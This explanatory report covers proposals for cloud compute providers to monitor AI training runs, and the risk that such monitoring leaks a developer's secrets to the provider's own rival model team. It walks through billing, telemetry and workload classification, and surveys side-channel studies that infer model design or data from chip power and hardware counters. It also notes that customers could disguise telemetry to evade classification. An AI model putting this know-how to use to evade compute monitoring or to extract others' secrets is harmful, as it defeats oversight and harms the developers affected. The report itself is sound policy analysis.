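# Information barriers between safety monitoring and commercial intelligence at compute providers

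## Why would a cloud operator be asked to watch AI training runs?

A compute provider rents out the chips and data centers that other companies use to train and run AI models. Since about 2023, researchers, officials and at least one large provider, Microsoft, have argued that providers should help enforce rules on advanced AI by checking who their customers are and, in some proposals, what those customers are computing. Several of the largest providers also build and sell AI models that compete with their customers'. A provider's own AI business could therefore learn from a safety check what a rival is doing. One possible remedy, long used in banking and telecoms, is an information barrier, which combines rules, staffing and access controls to stop information held by one part of a company from reaching another.

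The case for involving providers at all starts from the way developers, the companies that train AI models, get their computing power.

### What a provider sells

A cloud operator's basic product is time on chips. A customer's engineers connect over the internet, load their own software and data, and run whatever they like. The operator supplies the building, electricity, cooling and network, and bills by the chip-hour. US regulators call this infrastructure as a service. Many developers rent because large data centers cost so much up front to build and big operators run them more cheaply.

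Regulators worry most about training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data. The size of a run is measured in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that chips perform. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a well-run training job might get 40 percent of that. At that speed, a single chip would need nearly 8,000 years to complete 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold the US government chose in 2023. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips.

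Those chips also have to work as one machine. Each handles a share of the data or of the model, and they must combine their results at every step before the next can begin. Slow connections leave expensive chips idle. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on providers as regulatory intermediaries, states that training large systems with the technology of the time required chips in the same place, and that frontier developers used clusters of up to tens of thousands of chips. The single-site requirement may be loosening, and the newest US rule counts linked data centers together. Few companies own enough hardware for such training, whether at one site or several.

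That scarcity makes providers attractive to a regulator, because a government can reach many developers through a handful of firms. Providers also already meter usage for billing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) bases its proposal on these facts. It recommends a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies, and points out that a provider can convert chip-hours into total operations. On the assumptions above, 10^26 FLOP is about 70 million H100-hours, which no student project or ordinary business will reach by accident.

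Above the threshold, Egan and Heim wanted providers to verify a customer's identity before selling it large amounts of compute, a know-your-customer check that banks developed for their own clients. Providers would also keep records and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. For regulators, renting out compute has a further advantage over selling chips, because a provider can cap or cut off a customer's access at any moment, while nobody can recall an exported chip or control what its new owner does with it.

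Egan and Heim acknowledged some of the threshold's weaknesses. Training methods improve, so a fixed number of operations produces a more capable model each year, and the government would have to keep revising the threshold. A customer could also try to stay under it by spreading work across several providers. To catch that, they wanted competing providers to share information about their customers, and they asked the US government to publish guidance on how to do so under antitrust law.

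### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues went further than identity checks and set out four roles: securing infrastructure, keeping records, verifying and enforcing.

Securing is the least controversial, since providers already do much of it. They guard buildings and networks to keep thieves from taking a developer's training data, algorithms or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Heim and colleagues suggested that the law might require stronger protection for frontier models, as it does for health and defense data. A provider can do most of this without looking into what the customer is building.

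Record keeping means collecting and storing high-level information about customers and their usage. The records would help governments follow AI development, link large computations to real companies, and help investigators reconstruct events after an accident. Heim and colleagues distinguished keeping records from reporting them. In many cases the provider would keep the information and hand it over only when the law required, for instance under a warrant. For very large training runs, they thought regulators might want reports without having to ask for them.

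As a verifier, the provider would actively check things such as a customer's identity or whether a developer that crossed a reporting threshold had filed its report. This role would include monitoring the training run itself, mainly through workload classification, which means inferring from telemetry what kind of job is running. Telemetry here means measurements of how the hardware behaves, such as power draw and network traffic, without the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably use it to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much compute a job had used. They thought a provider would need direct access to the customer's code and data to confirm what data went into a model or whether the developer had run a particular safety test.

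An enforcer would act on what it found. For example, it might refuse compute to a developer without a required license, or shut down an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm. Private companies in other industries have similar jobs. Airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding to some, and banks must act to stop illicit payments.

Customers must trust a provider much more as its role expands from securing their jobs to monitoring them and then to being able to stop them. A developer wants its provider to keep intruders out, but it has more reason to hesitate if the provider studies its jobs, and still more if the provider can stop them.

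Heim and colleagues noted in a footnote that this could affect competition, and mentioned inquiries by the US Federal Trade Commission and the UK Competition and Markets Authority into the ties between providers and AI developers. They expected the effect of their proposals to be "limited and not broadly significant", because the measures would affect only providers with large-scale AI infrastructure and customers with workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more. They left a detailed discussion for other work.

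Limiting the scheme to the few customers above the threshold is a good answer to the worry that regulation would burden small firms, but it does little to address the worry about information. Those customers train the most advanced models, and a provider with its own frontier model would most like to know about them. Heim and colleagues also wanted the scheme to cover companies that use their own data centers, so that nobody could avoid it by calling a training run internal. A provider that builds models would then be checking itself as well as its rivals.

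### What the rules have required

The first US step, Executive Order 13984, came before the current concern with AI safety and addressed foreign hackers who rented American servers. President Donald Trump signed it on January 19, 2021. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules under which US providers would verify the identity of their foreign customers but would not have to learn anything about those customers' computations.

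President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a large model that could help in malicious hacking. The order set a provisional technical test, which included a threshold of 10^26 operations, to apply until the Department settled on its own. To comply, a provider would have to know at least who the customer was and that such a run was taking place. American developers had a separate duty to report to the government themselves.

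The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed on January 29, 2024, combined the two orders and set out the details. Providers would have had 15 days to report a covered transaction after learning of it. The report would have included the customer's name, address, ultimate owner, and source of payment, and the internet addresses from which it managed its account. For the training run, the provider would have reported the estimated number of operations, the expected start and completion dates, and information on training practices, including the type of chip. The report would also have covered how the customer protected its model weights and whether anyone had gained unauthorized access to them in the past four years.

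The Department thought one such report might take a provider twenty minutes on average. That seems optimistic, because the provider would have to ask the customer for some of these facts. The report was meant for the government, but the provider first had to gather its contents and certify that they were correct.

Two of the draft's worked examples show how closely the provider and the developer could be connected. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own computing infrastructure. The company must report if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a covered model. In the other, a company training a model for a foreign client realizes partway through that the model will be more capable than planned, and its duty to report begins at that point.

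In the law review note *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) criticized the draft for relying on a model's capabilities without explaining who would determine them or how. A provider can count operations from the outside, but to judge what a model might be able to do, it could need to see training data and other material that customers expect to keep private. Lu argued that compelling such access may be unconstitutional.

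The rule never took effect. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The older order on customer identity seems to have survived, since a March 2026 notice on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, lists it among the orders on foreign hacking and names only Biden's 2023 order as revoked. But Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no step on the rule after comments closed on April 29, 2024. A second tracker, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, also lists it as proposed and not enacted. The draft appears to be dormant but not formally withdrawn.

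Compute thresholds have had more success in rules for developers. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, uses one to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk" and puts the resulting duties on the company that supplies the model. A California bill from the same year also used a threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

US export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the same chips in data centers abroad. On June 26, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

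A binding rule, the Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), followed on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide a significant volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data center that takes on such customers later needs a license then. Centers that were already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

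Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed from US export law. A chip's TPP is its theoretical peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips.

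This threshold is low compared with the one in Biden's order, though TPP measures the rate of computation and 10^26 FLOP is a total number of operations. A customer with 760 H100s, running at 40 percent of peak, would need more than ten years to reach that total. Even the export rule that the Biden administration published in January 2025, which nobody enforced, was looser. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exception for "low amounts of compute", which allowed shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to an eligible recipient.

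To comply with the 2026 rule, a data center operator has to know where each large customer is headquartered, who ultimately owns it, and how much total capacity it can use across linked sites. The operator does not have to know the size or timing of any training run. However, the license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users of shops and social media. An operator that wants to rely on this exemption needs some idea of what its customer is running, which is a simple form of workload classification.

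As of December 2026, binding US rules on providers concern who the customer is and how much compute it gets, and the main rule is aimed at companies tied to China and other embargoed countries. Safety monitoring of training runs by providers is still mainly a proposal, though it has support within the industry. On December 8, The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would that day renew his call for the government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI on their infrastructure and report questionable behavior. Smith had argued for know-your-customer checks since 2023. Microsoft, which has its own AI products, would be one of the companies doing the screening.

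### A provider that hosts a rival

Google rents computing power to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. Suppose Congress revived the 2024 reporting rule and extended it to American customers, as Heim and colleagues had suggested for record keeping. If Anthropic then reserved a large block of Google's chips for its next model, Google's cloud staff would have to record how many operations the run would take, when it would start and when it should finish. Those facts would be very useful to the other Google staff who decide how large to make the next Gemini and when to release it.

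## What does the operator see, and what could a rival learn from it?

Google's cloud staff would know a good deal about Anthropic's next training run even without a reporting rule, because they rent Anthropic the chips. How much a safety rule would add to that knowledge depends on what records providers already keep.

Heim and colleagues sorted the data into five layers, drawing on conversations with providers and on the privacy policies of large and small ones.

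| Layer | Examples | Does the provider have it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes |
| Cluster-level telemetry | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes |
| Node-level telemetry | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do |
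| Code, data and settings | Training software, training data, hyperparameters | Normally no |

A node is a single computer, often with several AI chips, and a cluster is a group of nodes that can work together. Hyperparameters are settings engineers choose before training, such as how much text the model processes at each step.

Customers can falsify some of this information more easily than the rest. A customer can give a false name or hide its location, but it can hardly fake the number of chips on its bill, because the provider counts them. Heim and colleagues thought that customers could disguise their telemetry by changing how their jobs run, though this would probably slow the jobs down.

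### Identity and billing

A rival would learn little from the identity records of a famous developer. Everyone knows that Anthropic rents from Google, for example. Login records would be slightly more useful, since a burst of new accounts on a new cluster may mean that a project has begun. Identity records are more sensitive for a young company that has not announced its plans, because a rival would learn from them that the company has become a large customer.

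Billing records are much more useful. An order for a block of chips lists the chip type, quantity, start date and duration. A competitor could use these to estimate what the developer is spending and to work out whether it is moving from Nvidia's chips to the provider's own. It could also guess the launch date fairly well. A developer that reserves a huge cluster from January to the end of March probably hopes to have a trained model in April and to release it some months later, after testing.

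A leak about OpenAI and its provider Microsoft gives an idea of what such records contain. In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, the technology writer Edward Zitron published quarterly figures from documents on payments between the two companies. According to these figures, OpenAI's spending on inference at Microsoft's cloud rose from $547 million in the first quarter of 2024 to $3.65 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* cautioned that nobody had officially confirmed the numbers. If they are right, spending rose nearly sevenfold in 18 months, and a competitor could estimate from the bills alone how fast demand for OpenAI's models was growing and what it cost to serve.

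The same documents listed OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, which Zitron used to calculate a minimum for OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft had the payment figures because of a separate deal, and a company that only rented chips to OpenAI would not have them.

The same caution applies to a January 2025 staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. The staff found that one cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and that one called its partnership a "crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure. The partnership contracts gave the cloud companies much of this access. But any provider has to know a large customer's future orders well in advance to build enough data centers, so it would learn some of those future needs from hosting alone.

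### From a bill to the size of a model

A competitor with the billing records could also estimate the model itself. Suppose that a developer rents 100,000 H100s for 90 days and runs them, as before, at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

An older rule of thumb links this total to the model:

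C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations in the training run, N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter needed to process each token, plus about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Solving for both N and D requires a second equation. Research at DeepMind in 2022 suggested that a developer gets the best model for a given amount of compute with about 20 tokens per parameter, or D = 20N. Substituting this into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so N is the square root of C/120. For 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, N is about 1.6 trillion parameters and D is about 32 trillion tokens.

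These estimates can be checked against Llama 3 405B, because Meta has published the model's details. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a paper on diagnosing slow training jobs, reports that the model was trained on 16,384 H100s for 54 days. At 40 percent utilization that is 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which under the two rules implies about 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. The real model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta's own paper describes the 54 days as one part of the run, and a longer run would push the parameter estimate further above the true figure. A rival would still have learned the model's approximate size.

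Even the operation count is rough. Heim and colleagues assumed 34 percent utilization and wrote that 10^26 FLOP would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, but by the arithmetic above, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers can also get up to twice as many operations per second from the same chip.

Newer model designs weaken the link further. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, so N in the formula covers only the parameters active for that token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active, and an Nvidia model with 120 billion, of which 12 billion are active. A rival that knew only C could not work out such a model's total size.

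Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Producing the attempts is inference, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for training, and often runs less efficiently on the chips. A developer might use much of its 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP this way on a model with far fewer than 1.6 trillion parameters.

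A provider that knows only what it rented out can set only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model, since the customer could have split the cluster among several training runs or used part of it to serve its own users.

So a rival could get a good idea of spending and timing from the bill alone, but would want telemetry to learn much about the model's design.

### Power draw and network traffic

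Because the chips in a large run have to combine their results at every step, they work and pause at nearly the same time. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI data centers, an H100's power draw falls by about 80 percent almost instantly when it pauses. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) considers training steps of one to ten seconds and estimates that 100,000 H100s whose power draw rises and falls together would change the load on the grid by about 67 megawatts. A provider can see from its own power meters when a run of this size starts, crashes or ends.

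Swings in power draw may become a fainter signal for reasons unrelated to secrecy. They can damage equipment and unsettle the grid, so operators want to smooth them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that keeps the chips drawing power during pauses in computation. On one very large training cluster, the software removed the swings completely.

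Smoothing the power does not hide the network traffic, and a provider can learn more from the traffic. Jiang and colleagues, who include engineers at the Chinese provider Huawei Cloud, began their work because customers' training jobs often ran slowly and the provider's engineers could not tell why, since the customers kept their configurations private. The engineers had records of network flows, which show which machines exchanged data, how much and when, but not the contents.

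The flow records were enough. Chips that exchange data belong to the same job, and the software identified 19 separate training jobs on a cluster of 2,880 chips from one minute of records. It then worked out how each developer had divided the work. In data parallelism, groups of chips hold copies of the model and process different text. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers of one model. The software told the two kinds of traffic apart without error in five jobs of 1,024 chips each, also from one minute of records. In another 1,024-chip job, it reconstructed the timing of the training steps with an error of less than 0.3 percent.

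Jiang and colleagues could check the system's accuracy only on the company's own jobs, because they couldn't see outside customers' configurations. Those jobs were about a hundredth the size of the 100,000-chip example. Still, the system had been running since October 2024 on a platform that served hundreds of internal users and partner companies. It is the best public evidence of what a provider can learn, because a provider built the system with data already on hand and used it in ordinary operations.

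The purpose was harmless, and the customers presumably wanted their jobs to run faster. But a rival model team would want the same output because the step times show how efficiently a developer has divided a very large model over many thousands of chips. Doing this well is difficult.

Network traffic also hints at the number of parameters. *MonkeyTree* (2026), a paper on congestion in shared clusters, states that data-parallel training produces traffic in proportion to the size of the model. Someone who could estimate the parameter count (N) from the traffic, and the training compute (C) from the chips and hours, could calculate the number of training tokens (D) without assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The estimate would still depend on guesses about how the developer stores and splits the model.

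### Readings from each chip

Nvidia's chips continuously measure their own operation. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine of these readings, including power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and how busy the chip is. Every generation since 2016 has provided them, and collecting them once per second does not measurably slow the job. Because they show whether a chip is working hard or waiting, a competitor could use them to replace the assumed 40 percent utilization in the worked example with a much more accurate figure.

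Chips can also count events inside the processor in much finer detail, but this can slow jobs severely. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites a monitoring method whose detailed counters made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long, which no customer would accept for a whole training run.

Engineers in the industry already treat detailed counters as sensitive. *Penrose* (2025), which has a co-author at Nvidia, proposes a system for collecting performance data from chips worldwide so that designers can improve the next generation. The system would encrypt the data before combining it, because counters can reveal what application a customer is running. Heim and colleagues conceded in a footnote that some metadata could expose details of a customer's data.

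### Code, data and settings

The top layer holds the training data mix, the model's design and the training method, which are what a competitor would most like to have. Providers do not normally inspect or keep this material. In some of the partnerships the FTC studied, however, the cloud company got access to model specifications and development methods by agreement.

However, a ban on looking at code and data does not fully protect this layer, because researchers have recovered parts of it from telemetry. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tried to identify transformers, the type of model behind nearly all chatbots, from a chip's power draw and temperature. They assumed an attacker who shares a chip with the victim and has only an ordinary user's access.

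They ran eight public language models and eight public vision models on an Nvidia A40, a data center chip, and made 100 two-minute recordings of each. They trained a classifier on most of the recordings and tested it on the rest. It identified the correct family of language models 89 percent of the time on average, and 95 percent at best. For vision models, the average was about 85 percent. Within the families they examined more closely, the classifier was right every time about the design settings they tested, which were the number of layers or the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate words or image patches to one another). Accuracy fell only slightly when other programs ran on the chip at the same time.

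These results are less alarming than they sound. The classifier chose from a short list of models it had already seen, and four of the eight language models belonged to the same family, so always guessing that family would have been right half the time. For one of the perfect scores, it had only two models to choose between. The largest language models had about 3 billion parameters, and all of them ran inference on one chip. A frontier training run trains a new, unpublished design on tens of thousands of chips, and that design would not be on any list of known models.

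A provider, however, is much better placed than the attacker in the experiment. It can have months of readings from every chip, knows exactly how the machines connect, and can compare many customers' jobs. In response to the result, Nvidia advised turning telemetry off for sensitive uses.

Two studies from late 2026 concern the data that a model has processed. Some recent models compress the earlier part of a conversation into a fixed set of numbers, which they keep for later requests. Fu and colleagues showed that after such a model had read a person's text, an ordinary account on the same chip could infer that person's age from the whole chip's power draw. The stored numbers slightly changed how much power the model used on later requests. The experiment was far from spying on a stranger, because the researchers ran the victim's side themselves, knew which model it was and needed many repeated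 requests.

Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026), in *TRANSCOPE*, looked for traces of the training data itself. Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into numbered pieces. Words that were common when the tokenizer was built tend to have numbers close together, and their entries sit close together in memory. Unfamiliar text makes the processor jump around more in memory, and hardware counters record this even though the total running time barely changes. With these counters and power readings, Kalyanapu and colleagues could tell text that resembled the training data from text that did not with 98 percent accuracy, in models of 4.4 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Intel reproduced the results.

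These results fall far short of showing that a provider could identify a rival's training set from power measurements. The tests measured whether text resembled the training data, which is easier than showing that the developer used a particular document. Some compared real sentences with random tokens. Others compared Enron emails with medical research records, using a tokenizer built from only one of the two collections, which favors a method that depends on the tokenizer. The models were small and ran on ordinary processors, which have many more counters than AI chips, and the testers controlled the machine and chose the text. A provider also controls its machines, but it would need a way to run chosen text through the customer's model and pick out the resulting traces.

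I know of nothing in

 the public literature that shows anyone recovering the design of a frontier model from telemetry during training. The experiments do show that "no access to code or data" is a weaker promise than it sounds, and that the finer the readings a monitor collects, the weaker the promise becomes.

### What a monitoring duty would add

In six interviews that Heim and colleagues conducted in 2023 and 2024, commercial providers said they often collected telemetry and used it to understand customers' jobs and improve their own services. Heim and colleagues therefore expected that measuring customers' compute use would require no major change to existing policies on sensitive data.

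That may be true of the raw readings, but their example of a monitoring process goes beyond them. The provider would first list the hardware it rents out that could train a frontier model. It would gather telemetry from known jobs on that hardware, label each job by type, and use the examples to set thresholds or train a classifier. Any customer renting such hardware would then have to declare what it was for. The provider would run the classifier to check the declaration and investigate further if the result was unclear.

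The declaration would add the most to a rival's knowledge for the least effort. In the worked example, the bill could not show whether the 100,000 chips trained one model, trained several or served customers. Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to show that it had trained several smaller models instead of one large one. With that answer, a rival could rule out most wrong guesses about the developer's plans. A rival would also learn more from the completion date to be reported under the 2024 draft rule than from the end date of a rental contract.

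A trained classifier would give a plain label, such as "large training run", to readings that few people in the company can interpret. It needs labeled examples, and Heim and colleagues suggested that providers with similar hardware could produce them together. Accuracy matters for safety, but even a mediocre classifier could alert a competitor to a run worth a closer look.

Keeping records for longer would also make them more useful to a competitor. An engineer fixing a network fault needs recent data, but an accident investigator may need data from years ago. With an archive that goes back that far, a competitor could compare several generations of a developer's models and see how its methods had changed.

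A developer's answers to follow-up questions could reveal the most. Heim and colleagues compare these questions to a bank asking a client about a suspicious transaction. A classifier is most likely to give an uncertain result for a job that looks unlike earlier ones, and a job may look unusual because the developer has found a new way to train. The developer would then have to explain its newest method to a possible competitor.

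A reporting duty could also let a provider learn about computing outside its own data centers. Heim and colleagues wanted reports in a standard form so that they could be combined to catch runs split among providers. If providers received the combined figures, Google could learn how much computing power Anthropic was renting from Amazon, which Google's own billing records don't show.

The provider knows a customer's spending, chip choice and likely timing with or without a safety rule. The staff who handle sales, billing and the planning of new data centers have this information, so an information barrier around the monitoring unit alone would not stop them from seeing it.

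## How far do compute providers compete with the customers they host?

The harm a leak can do depends on the provider's other businesses. A provider that builds no AI models may know as much about a developer's spending as Google does, but it has no model team that could use the information. Developers now get their compute in four main ways.

| Who runs the data center | Examples | Main worry if the operator also monitors safety |
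|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | Google training Gemini | Going easy on its own lab |
| A direct rival | SpaceX hosting Anthropic and Google | Leaks to the rival's model team, or cutting off a competitor |
| An investor that also builds models | Microsoft hosting OpenAI; Amazon and Google hosting Anthropic | Leaks, added to what the partnership already gives the investor |
| A company with no frontier model | Oracle and CoreWeave hosting OpenAI | Going easy on a large customer |

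A large developer can rent compute from several of its competitors. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's main cloud suppliers. All three have invested in Anthropic, compete with it and buy its products. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, which owns the maker of the Grok chatbot. Google is a SpaceX customer too.

Spreading work across providers limits what any one of them can see. Anthropic has built software that assigns jobs to different chips in different clouds, so Amazon's records cover only the jobs it hosts. In September 2026, Anthropic began signing leases for a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and manage the data centers. Anthropic expects to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. If the partners don't build AI models themselves, the program will move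 some of Anthropic's computing away from its rivals.

### SpaceX and its two rivals

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis to Anthropic, a competitor. Roytburg (2026) recounts in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that SpaceX's chief executive had been attacking Anthropic on X three months earlier.

SpaceX had a practical reason to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Citing Bloomberg, Constantin (2026) reported that SpaceX could not make the site work for its own models because the network was aging, the building held several generations of Nvidia chips, and the connection to two other SpaceX campuses more than 10 miles away was too slow.

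Anthropic was using Colossus 1 for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, while SpaceX trained its own models at the newer Colossus 2. The original deal therefore posed less risk to Anthropic's secrets, because a rival can learn about demand and costs from inference but little about a model still in training. By June, however, the contract also covered capacity at Colossus 2.

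*Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compares what the two companies told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In June, SpaceX reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice after the first three months.

The deal had grown by October, when Anthropic put its spending with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion in its S-1 (the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public). The monthly bill would reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Either side can still leave on 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another.

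Google's contract with SpaceX is smaller, at about $920 million a month until June 2029, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). Kowalski's *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026), citing SpaceX's filings, reports that Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027.

Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short contract term. SpaceX's lawyers then told the SEC that if the Anthropic agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models. Anthropic thus depends on a supplier that could use the same chips for its own competing models if the agreements ended.

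### What investors learn

A provider that invests in a developer can learn much more than one that only rents out chips. FTC staff used the agency's legal powers to obtain internal documents on three partnerships for *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then, according to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

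The staff found that partners shared revenue figures and model specifications, planned AI chips together, and might place engineers in each other's companies. Database access controls cannot stop an engineer who has spent a year with a developer's training team from remembering what worked.

At least one provider saw learning from its customer as a benefit of their partnership. It wrote internally that it did not have time to wait for its own models to mature. According to the FTC's summary, it expected the partnership to help it "more quickly learn the 'art' of refining and reinforcing" such models.

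The staff warned that providers might use what they learned to build competing products, but did not report that any provider had broken a rule by doing so. They wrote that their work was not a formal legal or economic analysis. The companies' evidence went up to September 2024, and the staff anonymized or redacted much of it. The report gives the staff's views, not the Commission's, and Commissioner Andrew Ferguson partly dissented.

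The FTC also left open how the providers share information among their AI labs, investment teams and cloud staff. This is the study's most important gap for information barriers. The FTC could demand internal documents and still did not settle the question, so a customer is unlikely to be able to.

Anthropic described the same danger to investors in its S-1. Forlini reports that it warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "gain insight" into its business and compute requirements, which "could inform their competitive strategies", and that they might "prioritize their own compute needs". The warning shows that a developer with three large suppliers that are also its investors regards the problem as real. It is not evidence that a provider has misused anything, because companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

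The investors may have less formal control than the billions they invested suggest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes on its cover a class of shares that has almost no voting rights and is held mainly by "strategic business partners". Even without voting rights, a provider can still read its own billing records.

A provider that owns part of a developer has a reason to want it to succeed, but a small stake is weak protection for the developer. Suppose a provider owns 15 percent of a developer and uses leaked information to take $100 million of profit from it. The provider loses $15 million through its stake, so it still gains $85 million overall.

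### What a provider can gain or lose

A provider's lab could use a customer's information to copy the customer's methods without needing its code, even if the contract forbids this. Developers spend heavily on experiments that fail, and a competitor could avoid some of that cost if it knew which methods a developer had chosen for its largest runs.

Information about timing is easier to use but probably worth less, because the leading developers release new models so often that launching a few weeks before a rival brings only a brief advantage.

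A provider could also use the information to set prices. *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the investor Chamath Palihapitiya described how SpaceX might do this. If data center capacity became scarce, he said, SpaceX could give 90 days' notice and then offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. Musk replied that the notice clause works both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if compute became plentiful and cheap.

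Anthropic's income limits such a price rise. Doubling the $3.1 billion monthly bill would bring it to $6.2 billion, while Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or about $3.9 billion a month. Revenue may be much higher by 2027, and a provider planning to raise the price would want to know how much its customer could afford. Safety monitoring could help it time the increase, since a developer halfway through a huge training run, with no spare chips elsewhere, is in a poor position to bargain.

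However, the provider could lose the customer's payments. One unnamed customer accounted for 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. An analyst Roytburg interviewed in May estimated that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX that much every ten days.

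SpaceX seems to be putting its hosting business ahead of some of its own AI work. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reported that Anthropic and Google bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue and that Musk has sidelined some of the company's AI projects. SpaceX would be foolish to risk that income for a slightly better Grok, unless it expects Grok to be worth far more in the future.

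The provider's choice can be written as a simple condition. Misusing a customer's information pays if

G > q(R − A).

Here G is what the provider gains, q is the chance that the customer finds out and leaves, R is the rent the customer would have paid, and A is what the provider could earn from the same chips without that customer.

The right-hand side can be small even when R is very large. A developer would find it hard to prove that a rival used cloud records to choose its launch date, so q may be low. In a shortage, A is close to R because another customer will take the chips, as SpaceX told the SEC. Suppose SpaceX could re-rent Anthropic's capacity at 90 percent of the price. Losing Anthropic would then cost it $310 million a month instead of $3.1 billion. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected cost is $31 million a month.

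A customer that finds out may also be slow to leave. OpenAI agreed to move its work to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and FTC staff saw signs in its public code that the move was still under way 17 months later. Amazon and Google offer their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that uses those chips must also adapt its software to different ones if it leaves. Anthropic's software for using several clouds should make switching easier, but it took years to build.

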